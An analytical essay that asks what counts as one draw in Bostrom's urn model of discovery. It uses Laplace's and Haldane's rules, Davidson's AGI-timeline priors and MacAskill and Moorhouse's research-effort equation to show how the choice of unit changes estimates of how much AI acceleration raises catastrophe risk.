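# What counts as one draw in the urn model of technological discovery

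## The urn model and the claim that AI speeds up the draws

In the urn model of technological discovery, people invent things by drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a new idea or technology, and nobody can see its colour before drawing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the model in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) to ask whether humanity might one day invent something that destroys it. Other writers have since brought artificial intelligence into the argument. The argument is that if AI speeds up discovery, people will draw more balls each year and so run a higher yearly risk of drawing a fatal one. Whether that follows depends on what counts as one draw. It could be a paper, an invention, a new thing people can do, or something else, and there is no reason to expect AI to multiply all of these by the same factor.

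### Bostrom's urn

Most of the balls humanity has drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial. Others are grey, meaning moderately harmful or both good and bad. FBK Magazine, from the Italian research foundation Fondazione Bruno Kessler, gives oral rehydration solution as an example of a white ball, since it has saved millions of people from diarrhoeal disease. Its example of a grey ball is nuclear fission, which led to both clean energy and the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. A black ball is "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it".

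Nobody has drawn a black ball in that sense, though inventions have destroyed civilizations other than the inventor's. Bostrom grants that the European inventions behind ocean travel and overseas conquest could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. He does not credit wise technology policy for sparing humanity as a whole: "We have just been lucky." The luck has to hold on every later draw too, because people cannot un-invent something and so cannot put a ball back in the urn.

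Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", is an altered history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, a metal object and some glass would have been enough.

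In that world Szilard cannot contain the secret, because warning other physicists would reveal the danger to them, and some would discover it anyway. A government could shut every physics department, but the students would try to guess why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but would probably find the political will only after a few cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people end up living without glass or electricity, under constant police surveillance. In the pessimistic one, they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb, though the knowledge survives. The ball turned out grey because of a fact about materials that physicists established only later, so Szilard could not have told from the idea itself which of the two worlds he was living in.

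### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom calls the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball the "vulnerable world hypothesis". More precisely, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop nearly all serious crime, and the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states. People and governments also have the usual range of human motives, with many pursuing their own advantage and a few willing to wreck civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

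Bostrom defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. This is a lower bar than "destroys" in the definition of a black ball might suggest. Bostrom chose it because he thinks a disaster well short of extinction would already justify drastic countermeasures. He takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, except to say that nobody should be at all confident that it is false.

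### What a ball stands for

Bostrom never settles on one kind of thing for the balls to represent. He first describes them as "possible ideas, discoveries, technological inventions". After the easy-nukes story, he says that people reach into the urn again "with each act of invention". His exact statement of the hypothesis refers to "a set of capabilities", while the informal version refers to "some level of technology" and the abstract to "some level of technological development".

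The atomic bomb shows that these are different things to count. If balls are ideas, Szilard's idea on his walk was itself a draw. If each act of invention is a draw, the Manhattan Project made many, most of which concerned metallurgy and explosives and posed no danger to civilization on their own. If balls are capabilities, the draw came in 1945, when one government became able to build a bomb, and perhaps another came in 1949, when the Soviet Union did too. If balls are levels of technology, there is no obvious moment when a draw happens, because a level is a state that a society reaches.

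Bostrom's classification of vulnerabilities is loose in the same way. "Easy nukes" covers cases where "some technology" makes mass destruction so easy that a small number of malicious people can bring civilization down. Bostrom uses the same phrase for hidden risks, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter. For "safe first strike" and "worse global warming", however, the definitions switch to "some level of technology", and in both it is hard to say which technology is the ball. "Safe first strike" is a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track, one explosion can destroy fragile warheads a long way off, and missile launches are hard to detect. The danger comes from the combination, which gives each side a strong reason to attack first. In "worse global warming", the climate reacts several times more strongly to carbon dioxide than it really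 does, fossil fuels are more plentiful and clean energy costs more. The damage comes from the everyday behaviour of many people using technology they already had.

It is also unclear when a draw happens. Bostrom allows that a black ball may be hard to use at first, and imagines several years in which only people with particular training, in a particular type of laboratory, could do anything terrible with it. Elsewhere he imagines a biology laboratory that publishes an article in *Science*, and a blogger who then works out how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The article is the draw if we count papers, but the blog post is the better candidate if we count capabilities, because it makes the means of destruction available to everyone.

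Bostrom uses "technology" in the broadest sense, so scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques, ideologies and memes can all be black balls. One of his examples is an economic mechanism that lets criminal enterprises grow much larger. Nobody keeps a register of ideologies, although patent offices and journals keep some record of machines and scientific results.

None of this weakens Bostrom's own argument, which is about whether a black ball exists. If there is one in the urn and people keep drawing, they will eventually reach it, whether one counts the balls coarsely or finely. The argument even survives complications, such as Bostrom's tying some balls together with string. But a claim about how much faster the danger arrives is about a rate, which requires counting something.

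### The argument about AI

Bostrom mentions AI mainly as a tool of surveillance and as one possible source of danger. Other writers added the claim that it speeds up the draws, and the physicist Michael Nielsen makes it most directly. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) writes that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task, would act as a "supercharger" for science and technology. Such systems might quickly uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies capable of ending humanity, which people would otherwise have needed centuries to find or might never have found. Nielsen states that the vulnerable world hypothesis is about technology in general, and that AI is relevant because it speeds up discovery.

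A year later, Nielsen (2026) gave a figure for the speed-up in *Which Future?*. Nielsen describes the threats known today as the discoveries of "a very slow-moving species", and says the promise of ASI is to find unknown ones "ten or a hundred or more times faster". MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They consider AI that compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, and expect this to raise the "per-year risk of global catastrophe" significantly for many years.

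Neither Nielsen nor MacAskill and Moorhouse count draws. MacAskill and Moorhouse reckon in years of progress. Nielsen's factor of ten or a hundred applies to the finding of threats, which in the urn model is the thing to be shown, since more threats per year is just what a higher yearly risk amounts to. To get there from a general speed-up in discovery, the argument has to run roughly like this:

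1. AI multiplies the number of draws per year by a factor *a*.
2. The hazard per draw stays the same.
3. So the yearly risk rises about *a*-fold, as long as it is small.

The hazard per draw is the probability that the next ball is black, given that none has been drawn so far. The AI multiplier, the *a* in the first premise, is the number of draws per year with AI divided by the number there would be without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers publish 1,000 papers a year, that each paper counts as a draw, and that the hazard per draw is one in a million. The yearly risk is then about 0.1 per cent. If AI raises output to 10,000 papers a year, the AI multiplier is ten and the yearly risk becomes about 1 per cent. The proviso about small risks is needed because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a yearly risk of 20 per cent could not grow tenfold.

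Now suppose the same researchers made ten inventions a year before AI and make twenty with it. Someone who counts inventions as draws can describe the years before AI equally well, with a hazard of one in 10,000 per invention and the same yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. But the AI multiplier is then two, and if the hazard per invention holds steady, the new yearly risk is 0.2 per cent. The two forecasts differ by a factor of five and cannot both be right, so the hazard must have changed for papers, inventions, or both.

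Premises 1 and 2 therefore have to hold for the same unit. The argument fails if its tenfold increase comes from papers and its steady hazard from inventions. This mistake is easy to make because papers are simple to count, but most people would look for the danger in inventions.

The second premise can also be challenged on other grounds. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the standard reading of the urn, in which people draw one ball at a time and the colours are random and independent. The essay rejects this as unrealistic because independence leaves no room for one technology to make another safe, as cheap and effective vaccines could disarm an engineered virus. If the urn contains such antidotes, drawing faster may lower the danger. When an urn holds only a black ball and its antidote, a civilization that draws one ball at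 a time gets the black ball first half the time, while one that draws both at once always has protection. If people can survive for a while after drawing a black ball, drawing faster also shortens the wait for the antidote.

The essay's argument depends on every black ball having its own antidote. Its author thinks this is almost certain, partly because there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones, a ratio that already presupposes some way of counting balls. The argument also depends on the antidotes speeding up along with the dangers. Nielsen disagrees with this second assumption because defence against a new threat often takes a coordinated response by a whole society, which can happen only as fast as its institutions act. MacAskill and Moorhouse take a position between the two, expecting higher risk for many years while urging people to develop protective technologies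 as early as they can.

This disagreement is partly about what the urn contains. In Bostrom's broad sense of technology, a workable design for a treaty or an inspection regime counts as a ball, and the essay's assumption that a civilization would be safe if it discovered everything at once depends on this. But then the first premise has to cover institutions too. If AI makes laboratories ten times as productive but leaves legislatures as slow as before, no single multiplier fits both kinds of ball. The mix of draws shifts towards dangers that arrive before their safeguards, and the hazard per draw rises. Even a tenfold increase in good institutional designs might not help much, since governments would still have to agree to them and implement them.

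The candidate units for a draw range from research inputs to research outputs. The input units are research effort, measured in money or hours of work, and years of progress at some reference pace. Candidate designs come next, and include every design that a search proposes or evaluates, whether or not anyone makes it. Papers follow, then inventions and discoveries, then capabilities, which are things that a given class of actors can do at a given cost. The last unit is a new design space, the set of possible designs that a single discovery or tool brings within reach.

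## What the argument needs from a unit of counting

Each of these units gives its own count of past draws and its own AI multiplier. How much the choice of unit changes a forecast depends on how risk builds up over many draws. We calculate that differently if we know the hazard per draw than if we have to estimate it from the fact that nobody has drawn a black ball yet.

### How risk builds up

Suppose that we know the hazard per draw and that it never changes. Call it *p*. One draw is safe with probability 1 − *p*, and *m* draws in a row are all safe with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The risk over *m* draws is therefore

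1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If *p* is 0.001, ten draws carry a risk of 1.0 per cent and a hundred draws a risk of 9.5 per cent. Ten times as many draws bring nearly ten times the risk, as assumed in the argument about AI. Once the risk is large, it no longer grows in proportion to the number of draws. A thousand draws, for example, carry a risk of 63 per cent.

In reality nobody knows *p*. Pierre-Simon Laplace's way round this was to treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset, which statisticians call a uniform prior, and then to update on the record. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the history of the method and gives a short route to the answer. If we average over all the values of *p*, the chance that the first *n* draws are all safe is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance that the first *n* + *m* are all safe is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the later figure by the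 earlier one gives the chance that the next *m* draws are safe when the first *n* were, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The risk over the next *m* draws is the remainder:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For a single draw this comes to 1/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), with *s* = 0 because the record contains no disasters. Laplace's example was the sunrise. He took history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one.

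After 250 safe draws, the next ten carry a risk of 3.8 per cent and the next hundred a risk of 28.5 per cent. Ten times the draws bring only about seven times the risk, partly because the risk is no longer small and partly because each safe draw lowers the estimated hazard, from 1 in 252 for the next draw to 1 in 351 for the hundredth. The estimate falls because we learn more about the urn, which itself stays the same.

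A record of safe draws is weak evidence that all future draws will be safe if the future draws far outnumber the past ones. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote the mathematician Augustus De Morgan on a case where 100 instances have been examined and 1,000 remain. Even if the first 100 were all alike, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being like them. De Morgan admitted that this was "at variance with all our notions", and explained that people normally have other reasons for expecting uniformity. If AI greatly increases the number of draws, humanity will need such reasons to expect that the remaining draws will all be safe.

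### Four ways to count the same history

*A toy model for technological existential risk* (RobertHarling, 2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Laplace's rule to Bostrom's urn. It defines a black ball as a technology that leads to human extinction and estimates the chance of drawing one in the next century by counting draws in four ways.

| One draw is | Past draws (*n*) | Draws in the next century (*m*) | *m*/*n* | Risk |
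|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year, since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| A year, since about 1750 | 250 | 100 | 0.4 | 28.5% |
| A year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 1.6 | 61.7% |
| $1 billion of world output, since 1750 | 3.94 million | 37.6 million | 9.5 | 90.5% |

The arithmetic is correct apart from two slips. The post gives 28.4 per cent in the second case, where the formula gives 28.5. It also gives the person-years of the next century as 10 × 10¹², although the calculation uses 10¹², the correct figure for ten billion people over a hundred years. Using the larger number would have given 94 per cent. The estimate for output is based on the world economy growing by 2 per cent a year, which would make it about seven times its present size by the end of the century.

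The first two cases in the table use the same unit and differ only in when the count starts. Leaving out the 9,750 years before 1750 removes 9,750 safe draws and raises the risk from 1 to 28 per cent. RobertHarling leaves them out because most technology dates from the last 250 years. That is a sensible reason, but it also suggests that calendar years are a poor measure of draws, since people clearly invented less in a year of the Bronze Age than in a year of the nineteenth century.

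The post acknowledges its limits and warns against taking the model too literally. It concludes only that humanity probably has far more technological progress ahead of it than behind it, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that none will come.

### Why grain hardly matters and the unit does

RobertHarling tried draws of different sizes, found that the answer barely moved, and admitted to having no proof that this had to be so. The proof is short. Divide every draw, past and future, into *k* smaller ones. Then *n* becomes *kn*, *m* becomes *km*, and the risk becomes

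*km*/(*kn* + *km* + 1) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*k*)

The only change is that the 1 in the denominator has become 1/*k*, which makes almost no difference when *n* + *m* is large. The risk never rises above *m*/(*n* + *m*), however finely we divide the draws, and the original estimate was already within one part in *n* + *m* + 1 of that limit. For the 250 years since 1750 and the century ahead, the risk is 28.5 per cent if we count in years and 28.6 per cent if we count in months. Even if we count in half-centuries, with only five past draws and two future ones, it is 25 per cent.

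Grain does matter when the record is very short. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the risk for the next decade at one in three. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10 in 21. Sevilla and Erdil call this dependence on grain absurd, and recommend the value that the estimates approach as the trials get shorter. After *T* years without an event, the risk over the next *t* years is then *t*/(*T* + *t*), the same ceiling as above. For the seismologists, this is one in two.

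The proof also requires dividing past and future work into draws in the same way. Suppose 250 papers have been published and 100 are still to come, and researchers then start splitting each piece of work into three papers. The future count rises to 300 while the past count stays at 250, and the estimated risk rises from 28.5 to 54 per cent, although researchers discover nothing extra.

Changing the unit, unlike changing the grain, alters the ratio of future draws to past ones. When *n* and *m* are both large, the risk is very nearly *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is *m*/*n*, so it depends almost entirely on that ratio. The next century will contain the same number of years as the last one, but probably more person-years and far more output. This is why the last three estimates in the table run from 28 to 90 per cent for the same safe period. The estimated risk for a single year is roughly that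 year's draws divided by all the draws before it, which is higher for units that have grown faster. Counting from 1750, it is about 0.4 per cent for calendar years, 1.3 per cent for person-years and 3 per cent for output.

The AI multiplier scales this ratio, and its effect depends on the ratio's initial size. As an illustration, if AI made the coming century's draws ten times as numerous in every unit, the four estimates would rise from 1 to 9 per cent, from 28 to 80, from 62 to 94 and from 90 to 99. The century would become nine times as dangerous under the first unit, but less than a tenth more dangerous under the last. So even if the AI multiplier were the same for all units, the amount of danger AI adds would still depend on which unit is used.

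### Davidson's three kinds of trial

Davidson treats the same problem more carefully in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which estimates when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. The forecasts start from the record up to 2020 and are now old, but the method also applies to the urn. A trial corresponds to a draw, and success corresponds to a black ball.

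The field of AI began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule's uniform prior implies a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 per cent in the first ten years, and ambitious projects almost never succeed so fast. These early estimates also depend on the length of a trial, because there is no track record yet. The chance of success in the first ten years falls to 83 per cent with two-year trials and rises to 99 per cent with monthly trials.

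His remedy is to choose the "first-trial probability" deliberately instead of accepting Laplace's one half. He asks how often comparable efforts succeed, looking at technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build and at developments that transformed work and society. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for a calendar year, with 1 in 300 as the central value. With a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, and his preferred setting for how quickly failures lower the estimate, the formula becomes

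*m*/(*n* + *m* + *N* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. A larger *N* has the same effect as adding *N* − 2 failures to the record. Raising *N* from 2 to 300 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20 to 4 per cent. A 1-in-300 chance per year means a much smaller chance per month, so switching to months changes *N* along with *n* and *m*, and the answer stays the same even when the record is short.

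Davidson then changes the unit. In one version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years put into AI so far. He sets the new first-trial probability by assuming that his figure for calendar years suits a field growing by 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, and choosing the value that makes the two versions agree for such a field. He estimates that AI research was growing by about 11 per cent a year, so each year contains more trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 8 per cent.

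In another version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. This requires an estimate of how much computation a given amount of research can replace. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. After he also considers estimates of the computation that brains and evolution have used, his central figure for this version is 15 per cent.

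As in the toy model, the fastest-growing input gives the highest of the three estimates, which are 4, 8 and 15 per cent. They are closer together partly because Davidson ties the first-trial probabilities to one another. When he kept Laplace's one half and varied only the kind of trial, the estimates ranged from 14 to 71 per cent.

He counts percentage increases because he does not know even the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI will take. This choice greatly affects the AI multiplier. Suppose that AI raised research effort tenfold overnight, and that effort then went on growing at its old rate. The multiplier would stay at ten if trials were counted in hours, but if they were counted in percentage increases it would start near ten and fall towards one, as the running total of effort approached ten times what it would have been without AI. The jump would eventually add about 231 trials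 in total, the number of 1 per cent steps in a factor of ten.

Davidson addresses the problem of the start date by weighting the years before 1956 by world population, economic growth or the growth of income per head in France. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial would cut his estimate from 4.2 to 0.22 per cent, which he considers misleading because technology used to advance so slowly. With the weights, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern ones. In the toy model, these weights give about 200 to 280 draws since 5000 BC and a risk of 26 to 33 per cent over the next century. The gap between 1 and 28 per cent in the table came almost entirely from treating ancient years as equal to modern ones.

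The first-trial probability is harder to carry over. The track record of ambitious projects is a poor guide here, because hardly anyone is trying to find a black ball, whereas whole fields are trying to build AGI. If we use 1 in 300 a year anyway, for illustration, the toy model's 28.5 per cent falls to 15.4 per cent.

### What a safe record is evidence for

NunoSempere, commenting on the toy model, objected that it leaves out the possibility that the urn has no black ball. Under Laplace's rule, the risk approaches 100 per cent as the number of future draws grows, however long the safe record. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a correction that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932. Applied to the urn, it starts with a probability of one half that there are no black balls and spreads the other half evenly over the possible values of *p*. After *n* safe draws, the probability that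 there are no black balls rises to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the risk over the next *m* draws is Laplace's figure divided by *n* + 2. With 250 safe years, the correction lowers the risk for the next century from 28.5 to 0.11 per cent.

Under Haldane's rule, the estimated risk again depends on how finely we count draws, so this reply to the toy model is not decisive. The same history gives a risk of about 0.01 per cent when counted in months and about one in a trillion when counted in person-years. This is because, under the uniform prior, black balls make up about half the urn on average if there are any. A few hundred safe draws all but rule that out, and a finer count turns the same 250 years into many more safe draws.

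Davidson's remedy works here as well. Suppose we give even odds that the urn has no black balls and, if it does have some, put the first year's hazard at 1 in 300. Wagenmakers and colleagues' general version of Haldane's rule then gives a risk of 5.4 per cent over the next century. Changing the grain makes no difference as long as we fix that starting hazard per year. The probability that there are no black balls rises only from 50 to 65 per cent, which fits Bostrom's view that nobody should be confident of it. Haldane's original version would put that probability at 99.6 per cent.

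So the same 250 safe years can yield 28.5, 15.4, 5.4 or 0.11 per cent, depending on what we assumed before looking at them. We cannot tell from a safe record of this length which assumption is right.

NunoSempere's other objection was survivorship bias. If the true chance of extinction were 10 per cent a year, hardly any civilization would last 250 years, but one that did would have no extinction on record and would estimate its yearly risk at about 0.4 per cent. RobertHarling replied, correctly, that Bostrom's black balls need not kill everyone. A disaster can meet Bostrom's definition and still leave most people alive to record it. But the toy model as written is about extinction, so the objection still applies to it.

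Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, had made a similar argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They concluded that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would leave no observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it does not matter in itself that we could not have had different evidence. He compares the case to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. An angler who catches only big fish normally learns nothing about small ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. In the same way, humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk was low.

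Thomas also imagines a Martian watching Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. The Martian would have seen humanity die out if it had, and can clearly treat humanity's survival as evidence. A human who knows the same facts differs only in knowing "I am the human", and Thomas sees no reason why that should bear on the level of risk. The Martian case is hard to rebut, though some philosophers dispute how to reason about facts of this kind. The opposite view, that a safe record is no evidence at all, is also a problem for anyone counting draws. Laplace's formula would reduce to *m*/(*m* + 1), and the risk for the next century would be 99 per cent counted in years but 67 per cent counted in half-centuries.

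A more practical weakness is that every year without a catastrophe counts as equally safe in the record, including 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. Bostrom notes that President Kennedy put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, though some scholars think the danger was always low. NunoSempere suggested studying such close calls directly, which would use information that a count of draws leaves out.

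### Drawing with and without replacement

Bostrom's urn is one without replacement, because people cannot un-invent what they have invented. Laplace's rule still holds for such an urn if every possible number of black balls is equally likely at the outset. After *n* safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(*n* + 2), whatever the size of the urn. Zabell describes how the philosopher C. D. Broad worked this out for a finite urn in 1918, as Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had already done in 1799.

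Replacement does matter if we know what the urn contains. If an urn holds 1,000 balls, one of them black, the hazard per draw with replacement is always 0.1 per cent. Without replacement, the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent but reaches 1 per cent after 900 safe draws, because only 100 balls are left. This rise would be too slow to notice in a very large urn, but in a small one the hazard could not stay steady even if AI changed nothing about how people search. Drawing faster would also change only the date of the disaster, since emptying the urn means drawing the black ball at some point.

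Discovery has something like replacement too, because people often find the same thing twice. Redrawing a ball that has already proved safe raises the count but adds no new danger. Suppose researchers make 100 draws a year, all of them new, and AI raises this to 1,000, of which 800 repeat earlier results. The AI multiplier is ten if we count every draw, but only two if we count new balls.

### Five tests for a unit

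For the argument about AI to work, the unit has to pass five tests.

1. People can count the draws without already knowing which ones are dangerous. "Important inventions" fails this test if an invention counts as important partly because of the harm it could do. The count would then rise whenever the danger did, and the argument would go in a circle. Nielsen's factor for finding threats fails for the same reason.

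2. Repeats are recognisable. There has to be some way to tell a new ball from one that people have drawn before. If two laboratories make the same compound by different methods, someone has to decide whether that is one draw or two, and the rule has to be the same before and after AI.

3. The colour belongs to the draw. Bostrom speaks of vulnerabilities "opening and closing", as when a dangerous weapon stops being a threat to civilization because people can afford a defence against it. He also considers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol because they were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases as well, and he imagines a world in which industry had far more use for them. Whether their invention was a black ball in that world would depend on how much of them people used and whether governments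 agreed in time to stop. If the colour depends so heavily on what happens afterwards, the draw has no hazard of its own to multiply.

4. The hazard per draw is steady. Laplace's rule needs a slightly weaker condition that Zabell calls exchangeability: the probability of a particular run of colours depends on how many balls are black and not on where they come in the run. RobertHarling worries that black balls may lie further down the urn because technology grows more powerful, in which case the safe early draws tell us little about later ones. The argument about AI also needs the hazard to be the same with AI as without it, and it is doubtful whether any unit meets that condition.

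5. AI multiplies that very unit. AI adds no years to the calendar, so if a draw is a calendar year the AI multiplier is always one. An increase in one unit carries over to another only through an exchange rate, like Davidson's five doublings of computation for one doubling of research. He took that rate from seven years of data on a single image-recognition test, and AI that does research itself could change it.

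## Counting research effort or years of progress

Forecasts of AI acceleration usually count either the effort put into research or the years of ordinary progress it produces. The AI multiplier differs greatly between these units, even within a single forecast.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress in ten years is more likely than not. They illustrate this by replaying the last hundred years at ten times the speed, starting in 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. This replay speeds up everything equally, but people and institutions would not speed up with the technology. They therefore offer a second comparison,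 in which the same century of technology arrives at its real pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower forecast in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, and called this the "compressed 21st century". MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow his phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center" to describe what would drive the progress.

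Their own argument starts from research effort, and they measure AI effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to make the same contribution. In early 2025 they estimated that AI models of a given ability were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and that the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold. Together these would let the "AI population" grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent. They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort. This is the ratio of the two growth rates, 2,400 per cent and 4 per cent, and does not mean that AI does 600 times as much research.

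MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a conservative and an aggressive scenario for the decade after AI matches the whole human research workforce. In the conservative scenario, developers can no longer make training runs larger, but efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles each year. Research effort grows about ten-millionfold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up its own improvement, and research effort grows a hundred-trillionfold.

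To convert research effort into years of progress, they measure how fast technology advances using total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. They count productivity growth of 1.25 per cent as an ordinary year of progress. A hundred such years make productivity about three and a half times as high, so a century of progress in a decade means a rise of that size in ten years.

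### From effort to progress

The link between the two is an equation that economists use to model the production of ideas:

g = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is the number of researchers (or their AI equivalents), *A* is the current level of technology, and *α* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents *λ* and *β* stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

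The first kind is "stepping on toes". When more people do research at the same time, they are more likely to duplicate one another's work. If *λ* were 1, ten times as many researchers would make ten times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use *λ* = 3/4, so ten times as many researchers make only 5.6 times the progress, and a hundred times as many make about 32 times. Speeding up progress tenfold would take 21.5 times the effort.

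The second is "fishing out", in which people find the easy ideas first, so progress takes more effort as technology advances. With *β* at 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth that a given number of researchers can produce to about a fifth.

Technology can therefore grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. The gain from extra researchers has to cancel the loss from fishing out, which happens when *λ* times the growth rate of *S* equals *β* times the growth rate of *A*. If the number of researchers grows at 4 per cent a year, technology grows at 3/4 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. The definition of an ordinary year comes from this calculation.

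The values of the exponents come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). As MacAskill and Moorhouse report the results, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. If researchers never get in one another's way, so that *λ* is 1, this record implies a *β* of 3.1. If *λ* is 3/4, crowding accounts for part of the fall in each researcher's output, and *β* drops to 2.4. We can therefore infer from the record that *β* is a little over three times *λ*, but not the value of either.

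That leaves *λ* largely an assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some evidence that it is above 1/2, and an argument by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that it may be close to 1 for AI. On this view, about half of the apparent crowding arises because the most able people go into research first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. Additional copies of an AI model would be as able as the first. If *λ* were exactly 1, a tenfold speed-up would initially need a tenfold rise in effort instead of a 21.5-fold one.

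To make a century of progress in a decade, research effort would first have to jump 21.5-fold, which makes progress ten times as fast. Fishing out then also happens ten times as fast, so effort has to keep growing at 40 per cent a year instead of 4. Over ten years that multiplies effort by another 29, for a total of about 620. In practice effort would build up gradually instead of jumping on the first day. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would then have to roughly double every year, growing about a thousandfold over the decade.

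Their conservative scenario goes far beyond this. They find that a ten-millionfold rise in effort would make productivity about 50 times as high by the end of the decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

These figures depend on how we treat compounding. If we solve the equation for continuous growth, a century of progress takes a 2,700-fold rise in effort, and a ten-millionfold rise yields about 280 years of progress. The gap between effort and progress is very large either way. The table uses the original figures and assumes that effort would have grown by 4 per cent a year without AI.

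| Scenario | Growth in effort over the decade | Years of progress in the decade | AI multiplier in effort, at the end | AI multiplier in years of progress, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.5-fold | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A century in a decade | 620-fold | 100 | about 420 | 10 |
| Conservative scenario | 10 million-fold | over 300 | about 7 million | over 30 |

Suppose the yearly risk of drawing a black ball would be 0.01 per cent without AI. In the second scenario, the risk would rise to 0.1 per cent if the hazard is constant per year of progress, and to about 4 per cent by the end of the decade if it is constant per unit of effort. In the conservative scenario, the risk would be about 0.3 per cent if we count years of progress, and disaster would be nearly certain if we count effort.

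### Experiments, delays and equipment

So far the equation has covered only the thinking involved in research. Research also needs people to run physical experiments, laboratories to run them in, and time for the results to arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these needs will slow progress, but they don't think the delay will be enough to prevent a century's worth of progress in a decade.

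MacAskill and Moorhouse first add equipment and physical labour to the equation. Labour makes up about 70 per cent of research spending, so they give thought a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3. If physical inputs do not grow, the initial rise in thought must be 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and its later growth must be 43 per cent faster. We get a total rise of about 7,400-fold by the method that gave 620, and they allow for 10,000-fold. They compare this with a ten-billionfold rise in their conservative scenario, although their table for that scenario gives ten million, which is still a thousand times what they need.

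The weak point is the form of the equation, which allows extra thought to make up for any shortage of equipment, however severe. If some experiments are indispensable, adding researchers cannot make progress faster than those experiments can be run.

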